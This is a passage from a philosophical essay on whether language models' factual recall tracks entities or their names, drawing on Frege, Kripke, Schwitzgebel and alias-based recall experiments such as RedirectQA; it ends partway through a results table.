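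McGinn points out in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)* that Pierre could have formed his two beliefs from two books, one in French and one in English, without any direct acquaintance with London. A multilingual language model, which only reads, is in much the same position. It may have read about a city at length in English and hardly at all in another language, and its training may have done little to connect the city's two names.

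*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) examines whether models answer the same factual question consistently in different languages, and whether they map an entity's names in those languages to a shared representation. When this mapping fails, consistent answers are rare. Adding the subject's English name to a question in another language substantially improves both accuracy and consistency. The model must therefore have already had at least some of the missing facts, and the English name gave it access to them.

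That is what we would expect if the model had two poorly connected files. The comparison with Pierre is imperfect, because he holds an opposite opinion under each name, whereas a model may just lack an answer under one of them. The improvement might occur because the model learns from the English name which entity the question is about, as Pierre might learn from a friend that Londres is London. Or the English name might be a better cue for the fact, without the model treating the two names as names of one thing. Asking the model separately to translate the name would help distinguish these explanations. If it translates the name correctly but still misses the fact, it already has the information that Pierre lacks.

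### Narrow content

*Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe* discusses David Lewis's reply to Kripke. Lewis held that both reports about Pierre are true, yet that Pierre believes neither the proposition that London is pretty nor the proposition that it isn't. These claims could both be true if a true report only has to come close enough to what Pierre believes, rather than name the exact proposition. Pierre might believe that the city he has heard of as "Londres" is pretty and that the city he lives in is not, and these beliefs are compatible as far as he can tell.

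Chalmers applies a similar idea, narrow content, to AI systems. Narrow content depends only on a system's internal states, while wide content depends partly on its surroundings. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, a planet otherwise like Earth has a different liquid, XYZ, in its rivers and seas. Its inhabitants also say "water", but their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, so the wide contents differ. The narrow contents can be the same, roughly "the clear liquid around here". Chalmers thinks that describing an AI system's narrow contents would often be enough to explain what it does.

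For Guetta the pattern is reversed. The wide contents of "David Guetta is a DJ" and "Jack Back is a DJ" are the same, because both concern one man, but the narrow contents may differ. The first might be that a famous French producer is a DJ, and the second only that somebody called Jack Back is. Frege's followers can then be right about narrow content and their opponents about wide content. A tester can predict answers from narrow content, as from Salmon's guises, and use wide content to determine whether those answers are true.

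The drawback is that narrow content may shrink to almost nothing. If a model represents Jack Back only as "somebody called Jack Back", its thought is as much about a name as about a man. Chalmers also reports that one method of editing facts inside a model treats "Cheese" and "Fromage" quite separately, and he takes this as a sign that the method has not located a robust representation of the concept. A follower of Frege could say that the model has two concepts of cheese, but with enough such pairs, every difference between words would become a difference between concepts.

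### The misspelling objection

This worry is strongest for misspellings. Pythia-12B's answer changed to "actor" when the baseball player Stan Coveleski's name was misspelled as "Stan Covaleski". Changing one vowel hardly presents him in a new way, since most readers who know of him would see the same name with a mistake in it. So the model's answers can change even when the sense, as people ordinarily understand it, stays the same.

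Paraphrasing a question can also change a model's answer, even when nothing is misspelled. In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) had GPT-3.5 reword questions and compared its answers to the two versions. On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, the answers agreed only 61.5% of the time in one comparison, against 88.9% when the wording was identical. In one case the model answered the original question with the skier Brigitte Oertli and the paraphrase with Karin Dedler. Ohmer et al. call the versions different "senses", but they note that this is a loose use of Frege's term and that two expressions can have the same sense. The 2023 model they tested got fewer than 38% of the downhill questions right, so many of its answers may have been guesses, though they were much more consistent when the wording stayed the same.

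A defender of senses could accept that "Covaleski" has a new sense for the model. Frege's criterion allows this, since a rational reader might wonder whether Coveleski and Covaleski are two players. Unnsteinsson says that even "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" can produce a Frege case for someone who doesn't know that they refer to the same person. But if every string that changes an answer has its own sense, a difference in sense no longer explains why the answer changed, because it only restates that it did.

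The better reply is that misspellings cause errors of performance. A person who fails to recognise a friend in bad light hasn't acquired a second idea of the friend, and a model that makes mistakes when a name is oddly spelled may have failed to retrieve what it has stored about the entity. This reply preserves a sensible notion of sense, but it needs limits, because someone who thinks that beliefs are about entities themselves could explain "Jack Back" the same way. The Fregean view would then lose the cases that were supposed to support it.

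The two cases differ in what information the model already has. If it can identify "Stan Covaleski" as a probable misspelling of "Stan Coveleski" when asked separately, then its answer "actor" is a slip, because it had the information it needed to find the right file. If it can't, the misspelling is much like an unfamiliar alias for this model. In that case, only consistent answers about Covaleski's teams and birthplace that differ from its answers about Coveleski would suggest a second file, and so a second sense.

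## The view that it stores facts about words

Changing one vowel in Stan Coveleski's name changed Pythia-12B's answer about him. A sceptic can explain this without senses or mental files, by saying that the model stores its information under spellings, so a new spelling retrieves different information. People who say that language models only know about words may mean that a model has no beliefs, only associations between strings of text. Or they may mean that it has beliefs about names, for example that whoever bears the name "Pelé" played football. These claims can't both be true, because a model with no beliefs has no beliefs about names.

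### Associations without beliefs

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a model on its own only predicts sequences of words. In Shanahan's view, someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next in human text, though they seem to be asking about history. "Neil Armstrong" answers both questions well. The model completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" in the same way, and there the only fact at issue is the wording of a rhyme.

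In Shanahan's main example, Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, then asks BOT, a program built on a language model, the same question. Both answer "Burundi". Bob can look at a map, ask an expert or change his mind in an argument, but BOT can't. The model inside BOT might in some sense know that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is". Shanahan says that confusing this with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda is a category mistake. He points out that we can know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" even though "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact.

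This view can explain the Guetta case simply, without attributing to the model a belief about any man. "DJ" was a likely continuation of a question containing "David Guetta", and "actor" was a likely continuation of a question containing an unfamiliar name.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) describes a related difficulty for theories that explain representation by function. On these theories, a model can talk about Guetta only if it has a function directed at things in the world. Such a function is hard to find in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, because that task concerns probabilistic relations between words. Pythia-12B has had only this training, so the difficulty fully applies to it. Chatbots usually get further training, which Chalmers notes rewards true answers. He adds that even predicting text well may require mostly true beliefs about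 the world.

Shanahan's argument shows that knowing which word comes next differs from knowing a fact. It doesn't show that a model knows only which word comes next, since the prediction "Burundi" might depend on an internal state that tracks where countries are. Shanahan replies that no mechanism a model uses can in itself be sensitive to truth. That seems too strong if he means that these mechanisms cannot track facts at all, because people who write about Rwanda mostly put Burundi in the right place, and a mechanism that tracked geography would help to predict what they write. But finding an internal pattern that matches the world does not settle whether the model knows facts about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models can have similar internal geometries without being sensitive to the same property of their input.

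Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, object to the word "just". They argue that anyone seeking the simplest description of a model should not stop at token prediction, because the model could equally be "just" a number cruncher. They add that if the aim of training is a reason to describe the model as predicting tokens, similar reasons favour going a little further, to higher-level descriptions.

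This objection attacks a view that Shanahan does not hold. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he says that he regrets some of his earlier wording and that his concern is when the word "belief" is appropriate. He says the word's original use is in situations where, for example, someone goes to see whether a pot is full of water and then speaks and acts accordingly. The word fits a simple chatbot poorly, but it fits better as a system gains vision, the ability to retrieve web pages or run code, and eventually a body. A test of factual recall removes most of these additions, so it examines a system in the condition where Shanahan thinks the word fits least.

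Shanahan's reasons also have nothing to do with aliases. A chatbot that gave Guetta's occupation correctly under every name he has used would still be unable to check the answer. Being able to check answers might not help a robot recognise "Jack Back" as Guetta's alias. Name-dependent recall is therefore not evidence for or against Shanahan's position.

### Whether text alone can give meaning

More radical sceptics say that a model trained only on text cannot attach any meaning to words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagine an octopus that eavesdrops on two people on land and learns to use their words correctly. It can use "coconut" in a sentence, but that skill would not help it find a coconut.

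Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that this view assumes meaning depends on reference. They favour conceptual role theory, on which a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. For example, a postage stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that somebody will deliver it. We would still recognise stamps by this role if they were made of glass or too small to see. When credit cards became a form of payment, everyone could tell at once that a card would buy stamps. "Justice" has no object to point at, and most people who use f = ma cannot say what force and mass ultimately are, but these words still mean something to the people who use them.

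Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can teach such roles because people's concepts shaped the text. Similarly, measurements of the moon's movement can support a theory of gravity because gravity produced the movement. They cite work in which a model trained on text, with no visual input, recovered key features of how colours relate to one another. They don't claim that models have everything a person has. Reference is one optional part of a concept's role, and the octopus lacks that part of "coconut" but has others.

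Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, answer that one structure can fit many subjects. The pattern that defines "and" for true and false sentences also describes an electrical component that gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. The pattern alone doesn't determine whether it concerns truth or electricity. They also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical properties as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights.

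This is a good argument that the weights alone don't determine what a name refers to. But it changes what the words mean while keeping the text fixed. If Guetta had become an accountant, people would have written different things about him, and training would have produced different weights. So what a model learns does depend on what Guetta does for a living, through what people write. A defender of models still needs something more to explain why the information is about him and not somebody similar, such as the model inheriting the name's reference from earlier users.

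Names are the hardest case for conceptual role theory. Anything that plays the role of a stamp is a stamp, but two obscure DJs of the same age and nationality might play the same role in a model and still be different people. The theory also gives "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" different meanings whenever the model relates them to different things, even though both names refer to the same man. Piantadosi and Hill cite Frege's example of the morning star and the evening star, both of which are Venus. Their reply therefore answers the objection that text gives no meaning, but it supports Frege's view of names better than the view that beliefs are about entities themselves.

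### Libraries and invented names

A model without beliefs might still produce sentences about Guetta, just as a library has no beliefs but contains books about all sorts of people. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this idea, which they call bibliotechnism. On this view, language models are cultural technologies for processing and passing on written text, like books and printing presses, and have no agency, beliefs, desires or intentions.

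Lederman and Mahowald distinguish basic from derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet in the basic way. Only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce words that refer in this way. In a printed copy, or in a photocopy that a faulty machine makes by accident, the word refers to him derivatively, because it has the right causal connection to what the biographer wrote. If bibliotechnism is true, everything a model writes has at most derivative meaning.

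An obvious difficulty for this view is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald respond by first considering simpler programs. One copies single words at random from human text. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the result is a fluke and not a meaningful sentence. Another program copies a whole sentence but changes the name, producing, say, "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. They argue that modern models are similarly sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible. These models write intelligible text, but would presumably write gibberish if they had been trained on it.

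Invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name and give true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But it is very unlikely that anyone in the training text had called him that, so the name has no earlier use to inherit its reference from. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. In a stronger case, a model would draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and describe it using those names. They expect models to be able to do this but leave it to others to establish how reliably.

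A defender of bibliotechnism could look for human intentions elsewhere. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places and find trouble with each:

- People rate a model's answers during training, but models without such training can probably invent names too.
- The builders may intend its words to have meaning, but the same model built only to measure how probable sentences are would seem to refer just as well.
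- The user may intend the new name to refer, but the same request could come from a program that strings words together at random.
- The reader may supply the meaning. They think this the most promising reply, but a reader could also make sense of words that the wind had blown into the sand, and those mean nothing.

It would be simpler to say that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, and this would also predict how it would answer further questions about Starlight. According to interpretationism, a theory associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it is rational and has them. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, though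 they don't claim to have proved the theory.

How much more confident we should be depends on how good the rival explanations are. A program could produce much the same text without any intention, by writing a paragraph about Robespierre and then replacing his name. Even if the intention is real, it might last only as long as the conversation in which the name appeared. That would fit Chalmers's proposal in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs, each tied to the memory of a conversation.

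### Beliefs about names

If models do have beliefs, there is a reasonable case that these are about names. People have some beliefs of this kind. Someone who sees "Jack Back, Saturday" on a poster learns that a performer called Jack Back is appearing on Saturday, and perhaps nothing else about him. A model learns about everyone from written words, so all its beliefs might be of this kind. Like Frege's view, this one separates beliefs under "David Guetta" from beliefs under "Jack Back". It can also separate beliefs under "Coveleski" from beliefs under "Covaleski", since these are different strings even if they don't have different senses.

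Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further, saying that if models have any implicit beliefs, these are about statistical correlations between tokens. They argue that a New Yorker who is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University remembers things about trains and stations, whereas a model has stored only information about which tokens occur together and so has no memories about Jackson Heights.

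The first proposal concerns a fact about words alone, that "DJ" often follows "David Guetta", while the second concerns a fact about a person, that the person called "David Guetta" is a DJ. The second belief uses the name only to pick him out. This is close to what a follower of Frege would say if the sense of "David Guetta" were "the person called 'David Guetta'".

This view also requires more of a model than it seems to, because a model can't believe something about the bearer of a name without representing names, people and the relation between them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that a model can even represent its tokens as parts of a language, since the same kind of network can learn from images or proteins. If they are right, the model has no beliefs about bearers of names. But if a model can represent a person as having a name, it is hard to see what stops it from having beliefs about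 the person.

Chalmers calls it a tricky question whether a model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. The question arises because a pure language model mostly acts by producing words, and its initial goal is to predict them. He thinks models can represent the world more easily because they already use natural language and arguably inherit its meanings. His answer allows for both kinds of attitude, and a model could well have beliefs about Guetta as well as about how people spell his name.

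### What indexes a record and what it is about

Name-dependent recall seems to support the word view. The model recalls the fact only when the question contains the right name, so on this view the fact must be about the name.

A telephone directory shows why this doesn't follow. It lists people by name, and someone who looks under the wrong name finds nothing, but each entry is about the person whose telephone rings when the number is dialed. If a woman appears under both her maiden name and her married name, the directory has two entries about one woman, and the publisher may correct one and forget the other.

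Human memory can work this way too. A reader who has forgotten that George Eliot's real name was Mary Ann Evans may easily recall that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* but be unable to say what Mary Ann Evans wrote. We wouldn't conclude from this that her belief was about the words "George Eliot".

The directory doesn't show that models have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes a similar point about a dictionary, which carries information about the world but doesn't seem to know anything. The directory shows only that we can't infer what a model's information is about from how the model finds it.

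To repair the argument, a defender of the word view would first have to show that the names are isolated, meaning that nothing the model learns under one name affects its answers under another. Nishida and colleagues changed the name while keeping the fact and the correct answer fixed. This tests whether the model can access the fact from each name, but not whether the names are isolated. Better evidence would be an edit that changed the model's answers for one word but not for its synonym, or a finding that the model answers questions about a rare alias no better when its bearer is famous.

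Even if what a model stores under one name were completely isolated from what it stores under another, that would not be enough to show that it stores facts about words. Before Lois learns that Clark Kent is Superman, little that she learns about Superman affects what she says about Clark, yet her beliefs under both names are about a man. A defender of this view must also show that what the model stores under a single name behaves like information about a word.

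### Testing what follows

Claims about people and claims about words have different consequences. If Pelé played football, then somebody played football, and Pelé was alive at the time. Neither conclusion follows from the fact that "football" often appears near "Pelé", since the name of a footballer in a popular novel could also often appear near "football". A model that reliably drew such conclusions about real people, but not about fictional ones, would be doing more than recording which words occur together.

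Those conclusions also follow from the claim that the bearer of "Pelé" played football, so testing whether a model's belief is only about whoever bears the name requires a different question. Suppose Pelé's friends had given him another nickname and had called a boy who hated sport "Pelé" instead. The bearer of "Pelé" would then not have played football, but Pelé himself presumably still would have. A model with only the belief about the name's bearer should have trouble drawing this distinction.

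A similar test uses an invented name. Once a model has begun to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight", the fact that he was executed should carry over to the new name, but the fact that his surname begins with R should not. A program that replaced one string with another would carry over both. If a model makes this distinction in many new cases, it is separating facts about the man from facts about his name.

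No single question of this kind is decisive, because a model may have seen similar questions answered in its training text. The limited evidence is mixed. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers altered a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. That advice follows from the tower's location rather than its name, though a chain of word associations might also produce it. But when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model did not name the Eiffel Tower.

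## The view that belief is a matter of degree

The model that researchers edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome gave travel advice consistent with that location, but it failed to name the tower when a prompt started from Rome. A simple yes or no to whether it believed the tower was in Rome would not account for all of its behaviour.

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, avoids the choice by treating belief as a match to a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a given belief. Someone who believes there is beer in her fridge tends to say so when asked, goes to the fridge when she wants a beer, feels surprised if she finds none, and concludes that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The more of them she has, and the more central they are to the stereotype, the more appropriate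 it is to say she has the belief. How close the match must be is a matter of judgment and varies with the context.

A person can sometimes fail to act on a belief and still have it. If Joe won't admit to having beer because he is stingy with it, he still believes that it is in his fridge. Ignorance of a related fact is a weaker excuse. Suppose Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a type of beer. One could say that he believes de re, of a certain type of beer, that it is in his fridge, without believing de dicto that there is beer there. Schwitzgebel questions this description and would rather say that Joe is somewhere between believing that there is beer in his fridge and not believing it.

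Schwitzgebel's *In-Between Believing* (2001) defines a person as in between when it is not quite accurate to say either that she believes a claim or that she fails to believe it. Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, recounts some of Schwitzgebel's examples. As a student, Schwitzgebel knew the surname of Konstantin, who lived across the hall. By eighty he will have forgotten Konstantin entirely, and at some points before then he will remember the surname only some of the time. Roshini, a teacher, always leaves out 1 when she lists the low prime numbers, but she sometimes gives a definition of primes that includes 1.

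The stereotype for a belief includes conscious experiences, such as surprise at an empty fridge, which a language model may never have. Schwitzgebel has suggested the term "belief\*" for AI systems, meaning belief that need not have a conscious aspect.

Chalmers suggests treating models' unstable answers as cases of in-between believing. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, it plausibly has a false belief. If its answer changes with the prompt, it may have no definite belief, though perhaps it has beliefs relative to a context. When the context is the name used for an entity, this is close to saying that belief depends on how the entity is presented, but it doesn't require two names for the entity to differ in meaning.

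### A fact available under three names out of five

Suppose a musician has five names, and a model gives her birthplace correctly under three of them. On Salmon's view, the model believes that she was born there, because one name is enough. On Schwitzgebel's account, the model may be in between, but it would be a mistake to say that it has 60% of the belief, because failures under two names she records under would matter far more than failures under a childhood nickname and a misspelling. The stereotype also includes more than the direct answer. A model that rejected other birthplaces and named the right country would match it better than one that could only complete a single sentence.

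The percentage would also depend on which names the tester listed. If the tester added five misspellings and the model failed on all of them, the result would drop from three out of five to three out of ten without any change in the model. Rowbottom argues more generally that a stereotype may not have a finite number of dispositions, and it is then unclear what a proportion of them would be.

Rowbottom also objects that Schwitzgebel would have failed to recall Konstantin's surname even as a student if he had been drunk enough. If failing in some possible context puts a belief in between, then every belief is in between. The same would be true of models, since any model will fail if a name is garbled enough. Schwitzgebel's best reply is to excuse some failures, which he judges by how widely similar failures would occur and how much they would matter. A failure under one odd spelling may be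 isolated and unimportant. A failure under a name in common use is harder to excuse, and if the model doesn't know that the name is hers, it is in much the same position as Joe with his Budweiser.

A model might also agree that two names belong to the musician and still give a different birthplace for each. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if they were not. He regards them as in between believing and not believing it, and one could regard the model as in between believing and not believing that both names are hers.

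### Four standards for belief inside a model

Schwitzgebel looks at dispositions, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal representation of truth. They mean a mechanism by which a model marks a sentence as true or false, or gives it a level of confidence, and uses the mark in working out what to output. They propose four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

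- Accuracy: what a probe or other decoder reads from the representation is reasonably accurate on datasets where we expect the model to have true beliefs, or high subjective probability.
- Coherence: the representation is coherent and rich. To be coherent, it must satisfy the consistency conditions associated with belief, such as logical consistency or the probability axioms, and give consistent answers on sentences with the same semantic content. To be rich, it must work across logical combinations of sentences.
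- Uniformity: the representation of truth is consistent across different domains, and the same decoding scheme works in all of them.
- Use: the model tends to use the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, to determine its output.

These requirements apply to representations, so a wrong answer about Jack Back doesn't by itself violate any of them. A probe would first have to show that the model marks "David Guetta is a DJ" as true but not "Jack Back is a DJ". That mismatch would mainly be a failure of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein want the extracted belief to concern the state of the world that a sentence expresses, rather than the sentence's superficial features. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same verdict. A follower of Frege could reply that the two sentences about Guetta differ in semantic content,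 but misspellings remain a problem for that reply.

For the musician, the failure would be severe. Rewording is supposed to make no difference, but her five names form ten pairs, and in six of them the model would mark the claim as true under one name and not under the other. However, Herrmann and Levinstein do not say how much coherence is enough, and the model might still meet the rest of the coherence requirement, handling "not" and "and" correctly under each name. Failures of that kind do occur. In their earlier work, the accuracy of one set of probes on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the dataset included negated sentences.

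The conflict is also hard to explain as a change in belief over time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be, but two fresh conversations start from the same weights.

Whether the model loses accuracy depends on the dataset. It might show no problem on a test that used only canonical names, but it would score 60% on this fact if the test used all five of the musician's names equally. Uniformity need not decrease, because it concerns topics such as cities and numbers, and one probe might work equally well under every name. The model would most clearly fall short on use if it accepted that all five names were hers but still failed to apply what it had stored.

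### One number behind many answers

Herrmann and Levinstein are sceptical that anyone can find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide evidence that outputs can reveal more than this suggests. They asked whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, could predict its other answers about the same case. Their cases came from three tasks, with 500 cases in each:

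- deciding whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease, given a profile from a US health survey
- judging whether a particular player is a werewolf, given the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players have hidden roles
- predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average outcome

Each model answered 16 prompts per case: one for a numerical probability, two for a choice among five levels of likelihood, and thirteen for a yes-or-no decision. Twelve of the decisions formed four matched sets of three. In one set, the model had to decide whether to screen a patient if the rule was to screen when the probability of disease was at least 10%, whether to take a bet that gained nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise, and whether to screen if a missed case was nine times as bad as a needless screening. Someone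 maximising the expected payoff would make the same choice in all three.

Smolin and Wilder represent the model's degree of belief about each case as a number z between 0 and 1. The probability that the model reports varies randomly around z. If p is the chance that it says "yes" to a given decision prompt, then

log[p / (1 − p)] = α + β log[z / (1 − z)], with β > 0.

Each prompt has its own α and β, which set the value of z at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Because β is positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Without restrictions like this, a single number could encode any behaviour, and success would mean little. The method also treats the answers as independent once z is fixed, so z has to account for any correlation between them.

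The researchers fitted these values on one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They tested nine models: three sizes of Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra.

For the highly capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly (guessing would give 50%) and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and predictability broadly rose with general capability. Giving each case two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the strongest models, predictions stayed accurate even for a task or a style of decision prompt left out of the fitting. For the best models, the reported probability alone gave over 90% of the full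 method's predictive performance. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to say "yes" when the decision was framed as a bet, an effect largely absent in the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder also had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case and then report probabilities. About half of the variation in the reported probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. To that extent, a degree of belief is a property of a particular conversation as well as of the model's weights.

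This is good evidence that degrees of belief can predict what capable models do, but it doesn't show that those degrees stay the same when a name changes. The prompts vary the question and keep the description of the case fixed. The kidney patients have no names, and the Werewolf prompts call the suspect by one name throughout. Most of the details are also in the prompt, whereas factual recall depends on the weights. One could extend the method by asking about people under several names and comparing how well one z per person and one z per name predict the answers. If one z per person predicted them just as well, the model's degree of belief would depend on the person rather than the name.

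This extension would suit facts that researchers implant by fine-tuning (training a finished model further), because the researchers choose which name appears in the training text. The two Eiffel Tower tests changed the question and kept the tower's usual name, so they show how far the implanted fact spread to other questions but not whether it would spread to another name for the tower.

### Confidence and stability

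A single degree of belief can run together how confident a model is in a claim and how far its confidence stays the same across names. Three imaginary models show the difference, using the claim that Guetta, alias Jack Back, is a DJ:

| Model | Confidence under "David Guetta" | Confidence under "Jack Back" | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 52.5% | 85 points |
| B | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 0 points |
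| C | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 points |

Models A and B have the same average, but only B is unsure whether the man is a DJ, and it is unsure under both names. Suppose each can take a bet that gains two points if he is a DJ and loses one if he isn't. At 52.5%, the expected gain is 0.575 points, so B should accept under either name. Model A expects to gain 1.85 points under "David Guetta" and to lose 0.7 under "Jack Back", so it should accept only the first bet, although its average would predict that it accepts both.

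Weighting the names by how often people use them doesn't solve the problem. If 99 questions in 100 use "David Guetta", A's average rises to 94.15%, which describes its usual behaviour well but almost completely hides its failure with Jack Back.

Scoring the models for accuracy can mislead too. A common method squares the difference between the model's confidence and the truth, so lower scores are better. Averaged over the two names, A scores about 0.41 and B about 0.23. B looks more accurate, even though only A has high confidence in the fact under one of the names.

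Schwitzgebel accepts that belief comes in degrees of certainty, but denies that this explains people like Roshini, who confidently say one thing in one situation and the opposite in another. Rowbottom replies that in-between believing might just be a degree of belief that is highly sensitive to context. Even if Rowbottom is right, a description of model A needs to include both its confidence in each context and how much that confidence changes between contexts.

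### Whether degrees only redescribe the problem

A critic may object that calling Pythia-12B "in between" only restates that it answers correctly under one name and wrongly under another. Moore (2023) draws the distinction behind this objection in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. Superficial accounts, such as Schwitzgebel's, identify a belief with a pattern in surface phenomena, while deep accounts identify it with whatever causes the pattern.

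Rowbottom illustrates the attraction of a deep account with a man who skates warily on thin ice and shudders at the thought of an accident, but doesn't warn anyone else. The man has only some of the dispositions that go with believing the ice is dangerous, yet he may be quite sure that it is and hope to see somebody fall in. Schwitzgebel can excuse the man's silence because the man is hiding what he believes, but only if Schwitzgebel knows why he is silent. Likewise, we can't decide whether to excuse a model's wrong answer about Jack Back without some idea of what caused it.

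But the critic dismisses description too quickly. Smolin and Wilder also inferred their z from behaviour alone, and it predicted answers they had not used to infer it. A dispositional account can also distinguish two models that give the same answer now but would respond differently after learning that Jack Back is David Guetta.

Calling a model's belief "in between" predicts very little without such details. We can predict much more from a record of the model's confidence under each of the musician's five names, but not whether it would succeed under a sixth. To predict that, we would need to know why the model can recall the fact under some names and not others, for example because some appeared more often in the training text.

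## Does recall follow the name or the entity?

The four views of belief don't say how a model stores facts, but each suits some arrangements better than others, and these arrangements predict different patterns of right and wrong answers:

- If a model stores Guetta's occupation once, for the man himself, then any name that it recognises as his should retrieve it. Text that uses one of his names should also improve the model's answers under the others. This suits the view that beliefs are about entities themselves, although Salmon's version of that view needs only one name to work.
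- If a model has a separate file for each way of thinking of Guetta, it should miss the fact under names that it doesn't treat as his and recover it after learning that they are.
- If storage is name-indexed, then particular names give access to a fact, and the entity under any name does not. Success under "Jack Back" should depend on how often "Jack Back" appears in the training text, and not on how much people write about "David Guetta". This is what someone who thinks models know only about words would most naturally expect.

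Someone who thinks belief comes in degrees can accept any mixture of these patterns, so the interesting question for them is how much of each there is.

### Changing only the name

Nishida and colleagues built a set of questions called RedirectQA from Wikipedia's redirects, the pages that forward a reader from one title to another. For example, "NYT" redirects to "The New York Times". Editors often label a redirect with the reason for it, such as that the title is an initialism, a birth name or a misspelling. Nishida and colleagues kept 33 labels that clearly mark a different form of the same name. They left out others, such as the label for books, because a book's title may redirect to the article about its author but isn't a name for the author.

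The facts come from Wikidata, a database that records each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Guetta, occupation, DJ). RedirectQA has 14,672 facts covering 16 relations. Pairing each fact with the subject's canonical name and with one or more aliases gives 30,560 pairs, 15,888 of them with an alias. The 13 models were four sizes of Pythia, two of OpenSciRef, four of OLMo 2, one Llama 3.1 model, one Qwen 3 model and GPT-4o-mini. Before the question, each prompt gave the model fifteen solved examples about other relations, all of which used canonical names.

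A model counts as consistent on a fact if it is right under both the entity's canonical name and a given alias, or wrong under both. This measure counts even two different wrong answers as consistent, so a model that knew nothing would get a perfect score. Nishida and colleagues therefore separate the cases where the model is right under the canonical name from those where it is wrong.

Every class of model, including GPT-4o-mini, sometimes switched between right and wrong answers when only the name changed. Spelling variants, such as a missing accent or a different capital letter, had the least effect. For example, Pythia-12B placed J. M. Coetzee's birth in Cape Town with or without the full stops after his initials. Alternative names and abbreviations had the most effect, and common errors such as "Christian Ronaldo" came in between. Initialisms were especially hard, while long names were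 easier, perhaps because a long name often contains part of the familiar one. Larger models in a family were usually more consistent than smaller ones. The pattern was much the same with reworded questions.

An alias should work better the more it resembles the usual name, whether a model stores facts under strings or under entities, so this ordering doesn't distinguish between the two. A model that stores facts under entities must still recognise whom a name stands for, which is easier when the alias looks familiar.

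Some of the changes may reflect ambiguous names rather than failures. The 33 labels include surnames and given names used alone, and *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) points out that "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle. Nishida and colleagues removed any alias that exactly matched the English label of another entity in Wikidata. This filter can't remove every shared surname, so a model that answered correctly about a different person could still be marked wrong.

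### How often an alias loses the fact

Nishida and colleagues had earlier run a pilot with Pythia-12B on PopQA, an existing question set to which they added aliases. It covered 4,292 facts and compared the canonical name with an alias 14,489 times:

| | Right under the canonical name | Wrong under the canonical name |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the alias | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong under the alias | 2,821 | 6,775 |

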